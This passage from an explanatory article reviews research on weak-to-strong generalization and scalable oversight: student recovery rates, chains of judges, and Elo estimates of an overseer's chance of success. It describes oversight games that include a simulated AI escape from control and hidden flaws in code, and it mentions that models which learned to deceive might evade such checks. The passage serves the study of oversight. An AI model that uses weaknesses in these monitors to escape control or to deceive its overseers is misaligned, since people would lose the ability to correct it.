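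How much students recovered depended on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, a GPT-4 student with a teacher at the level of the much older GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40 percent when the teacher was not much weaker, and almost nothing with the smallest teachers. In reward modeling, the task closest to judging, students learn to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and they recovered only about 10 percent.

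A student can outperform its teacher because it already has much of the relevant ability from earlier training, and the labels mainly indicate which task to apply it to. Suppose a teacher mislabels 30 percent of film reviews at random. The simplest rule that fits its labels is still to label each review by its true sentiment. If the teacher instead mislabels every sarcastic review, the student can learn to make the same mistake. Goel and colleagues attribute the gains to complementary knowledge, meaning that each model has knowledge the other lacks. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors, even though the training rewarded them for copying.

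The results improved further when training also rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions where these contradicted the labels. With the largest student and the weakest teacher, this reward raised the typical recovery on language questions from about 25 to nearly 80 percent. It helped little or did harm when the two models were close in ability.

These students had a safer task than a solver trained against a judge, because the teacher labeled a fixed set of examples and the student couldn't search for answers that the teacher overrates. Burns and colleagues left out the later step in which a solver trains against the student's ratings. The models had also read a great deal of human writing on the tasks, and knowledge beyond human level might be harder to draw out with weak labels.

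### Where the gains disappear

Students can still absorb their teacher's mistakes if training goes on too long. In reward modeling with a large gap between teacher and student, accuracy often rose and then dropped before the student had finished one pass through the data. On language questions, using true labels to choose the stopping point would have recovered another 15 percent of the gap.

More labels from the teacher can erase the student's advantage. According to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a larger student outperforms its teacher only while teacher-labeled data is limited, and with enough data it matches the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes similar limits in theoretical work, which attributes the student's gains to its greater capacity, constraints on how closely it fits the labels, or stopping training early.

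The teacher's labels also get worse when the subject is unfamiliar. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained teacher image classifiers on ordinary photographs and had them label distorted ones. The student did worse than its teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of distortion.

In a medical version of the experiment, a small Qwen model was trained on Indian exam questions and then labeled questions from MedQA. This teacher was right 25.7 percent of the time, about what guessing would achieve with four options. Meditron-70B, a medical model, reached 27.6 percent with the teacher's labels and 36.4 percent with true ones, so it recovered 17.5 percent of the gap. The smaller Meditron-7B recovered 17.9 percent, a gain of only 0.3 points. Because the teacher could barely answer the questions, the experiment is a poor test of whether a competent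 medical teacher could help.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports the highest recovery. They had nine Claude agents at Anthropic look for better training methods. On the task of judging chat replies, the agents recovered 97 percent of the gap in five days, while two of the researchers had recovered 23 percent after a week of tuning existing methods. However, the agents could make unlimited submissions to a program that scored their predictions against the true labels, which a developer without such labels couldn't do. Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on other tasks. One worked on both mathematics and code, while the other failed on code. A trial with a larger Claude model and Anthropic's own training system gained half a point, which could be due to chance.

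Choosing the most accurate teacher isn't always best either. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyzes students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. Such a student inherits the teacher errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Li and Cai prove that unlabeled data alone can't always reveal which case applies, though a modest number of trusted labels may settle it. This supports the view that mistakes shared by teacher and student can matter more than how the teacher ranks in accuracy.

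### Chains of judges

If a judge works best when the solver is only slightly ahead, developers could try to cover a large gap in ability in small steps. People would check a first model, use it to oversee a somewhat stronger one, and then use that model to oversee the next. In recursive reward modeling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, people use the models they have already trained to help them evaluate the next one.

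Burns and colleagues tested a simple chain by passing labels through two models of intermediate size before training the largest. This clearly improved results on chess, where large gaps between the weaker and stronger models had hurt performance most. It helped only slightly on language questions and not at all in reward modeling.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give a mathematical account of such chains, which they call nested scalable oversight. They had models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or catch an opponent. The games were debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a simulated attempt by an AI to escape control. Each model received two scores per game, one as overseer and one as opponent, on the Elo scale that chess players use. The overseer's chance of winning is

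p = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's score − overseer's score) / 400))

Equal scores give 50 percent, and an overseer 400 points behind wins 1 game in 11, or about 9 percent.

These scores measure skill at one game, whereas general capability, g, comes from a model's rating on Chatbot Arena. Engels and colleagues link the two with a line that is flat at both ends:

- up to a threshold g₁, the game score stays at its minimum, because the model can't play competently
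- between g₁ and g₂, it rises by α points for each point of general capability
- above g₂, it stays at its maximum, because there is nothing left to improve

Separate lines relate the overseer's and the opponent's results to general capability, and their slopes help determine whether oversight gets easier or harder as models improve. In debate, judges improved with general capability while debaters stayed about the same, although neither changed much on one of the four question sets. In the code game, the opponent's results improved more with general capability than the overseer's did.

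### Few large steps or many small ones

A chain succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but the chain then needs more of them.

The trade-off is easy to calculate if both slopes are 1 and neither line has reached a flat part. Suppose the final model is 500 general points above the first overseer. With n equal steps, each opponent's lead over its overseer is 500/n points, minus any advantage the game gives overseers. The next table shows the chance that the whole chain succeeds for three sizes of that advantage.

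| Steps | No advantage | 200-point advantage | 600-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 64% |
| 2 | 4% | 18% | 78% |
| 3 | 2% | 16% | 79% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 3% | 66% |

A chain helps only when the game favors the overseer, and even then ten steps are too many here. Without an advantage, an overseer loses more than half the time at every step, so each added step lowers the chance of overall success. A single step is also best when the opponent has the advantage.

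Engels and colleagues applied the method to their four games, using the fitted lines and the best number of steps. For a final model 400 general points above the first overseer, the estimated chance of success was 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for the code game and 9.4 percent for the escape simulation. The debate figure is only slightly better than chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right 50 percent of the time. The estimates were lower for larger gaps.

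These percentages are extrapolations, because the researchers ran only single games, not chains. The calculation treats the steps as independent and assumes that a model that passes one step can be trusted as the next overseer. If each model takes on the false beliefs of the one before it, a mistake about the radial nerve could pass through the whole chain. The method also assumes that developers have models at each intermediate level and that no score plateaus. The opponents were ordinary models instructed to play a role, and a model that learned to deceive during training might behave differently.

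### From exam scores to Elo

On Chatbot Arena, a 400-point Elo lead means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 10 times out of 11. Exam accuracy doesn't translate directly into such a lead, but one could treat each exam question as an opponent and convert the odds of a right answer into Elo points. By that method, Zhan and colleagues' results would put GPT-oss-20B 117 points above Llama-3.1-8B on MedQA, where the models scored 79.0 and 65.8 percent, but 42 points below it on PubMedQA.

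Neither number is on the Arena's scale, which reflects people's preferences in general conversation. The conversion is also very sensitive near the top, where going from 98 to 99 percent adds about 122 points, more than the 13-point difference on MedQA. To estimate a medical judge's chance of success, researchers would have to have many models oversee one another on medical questions and fit the two lines to the results.
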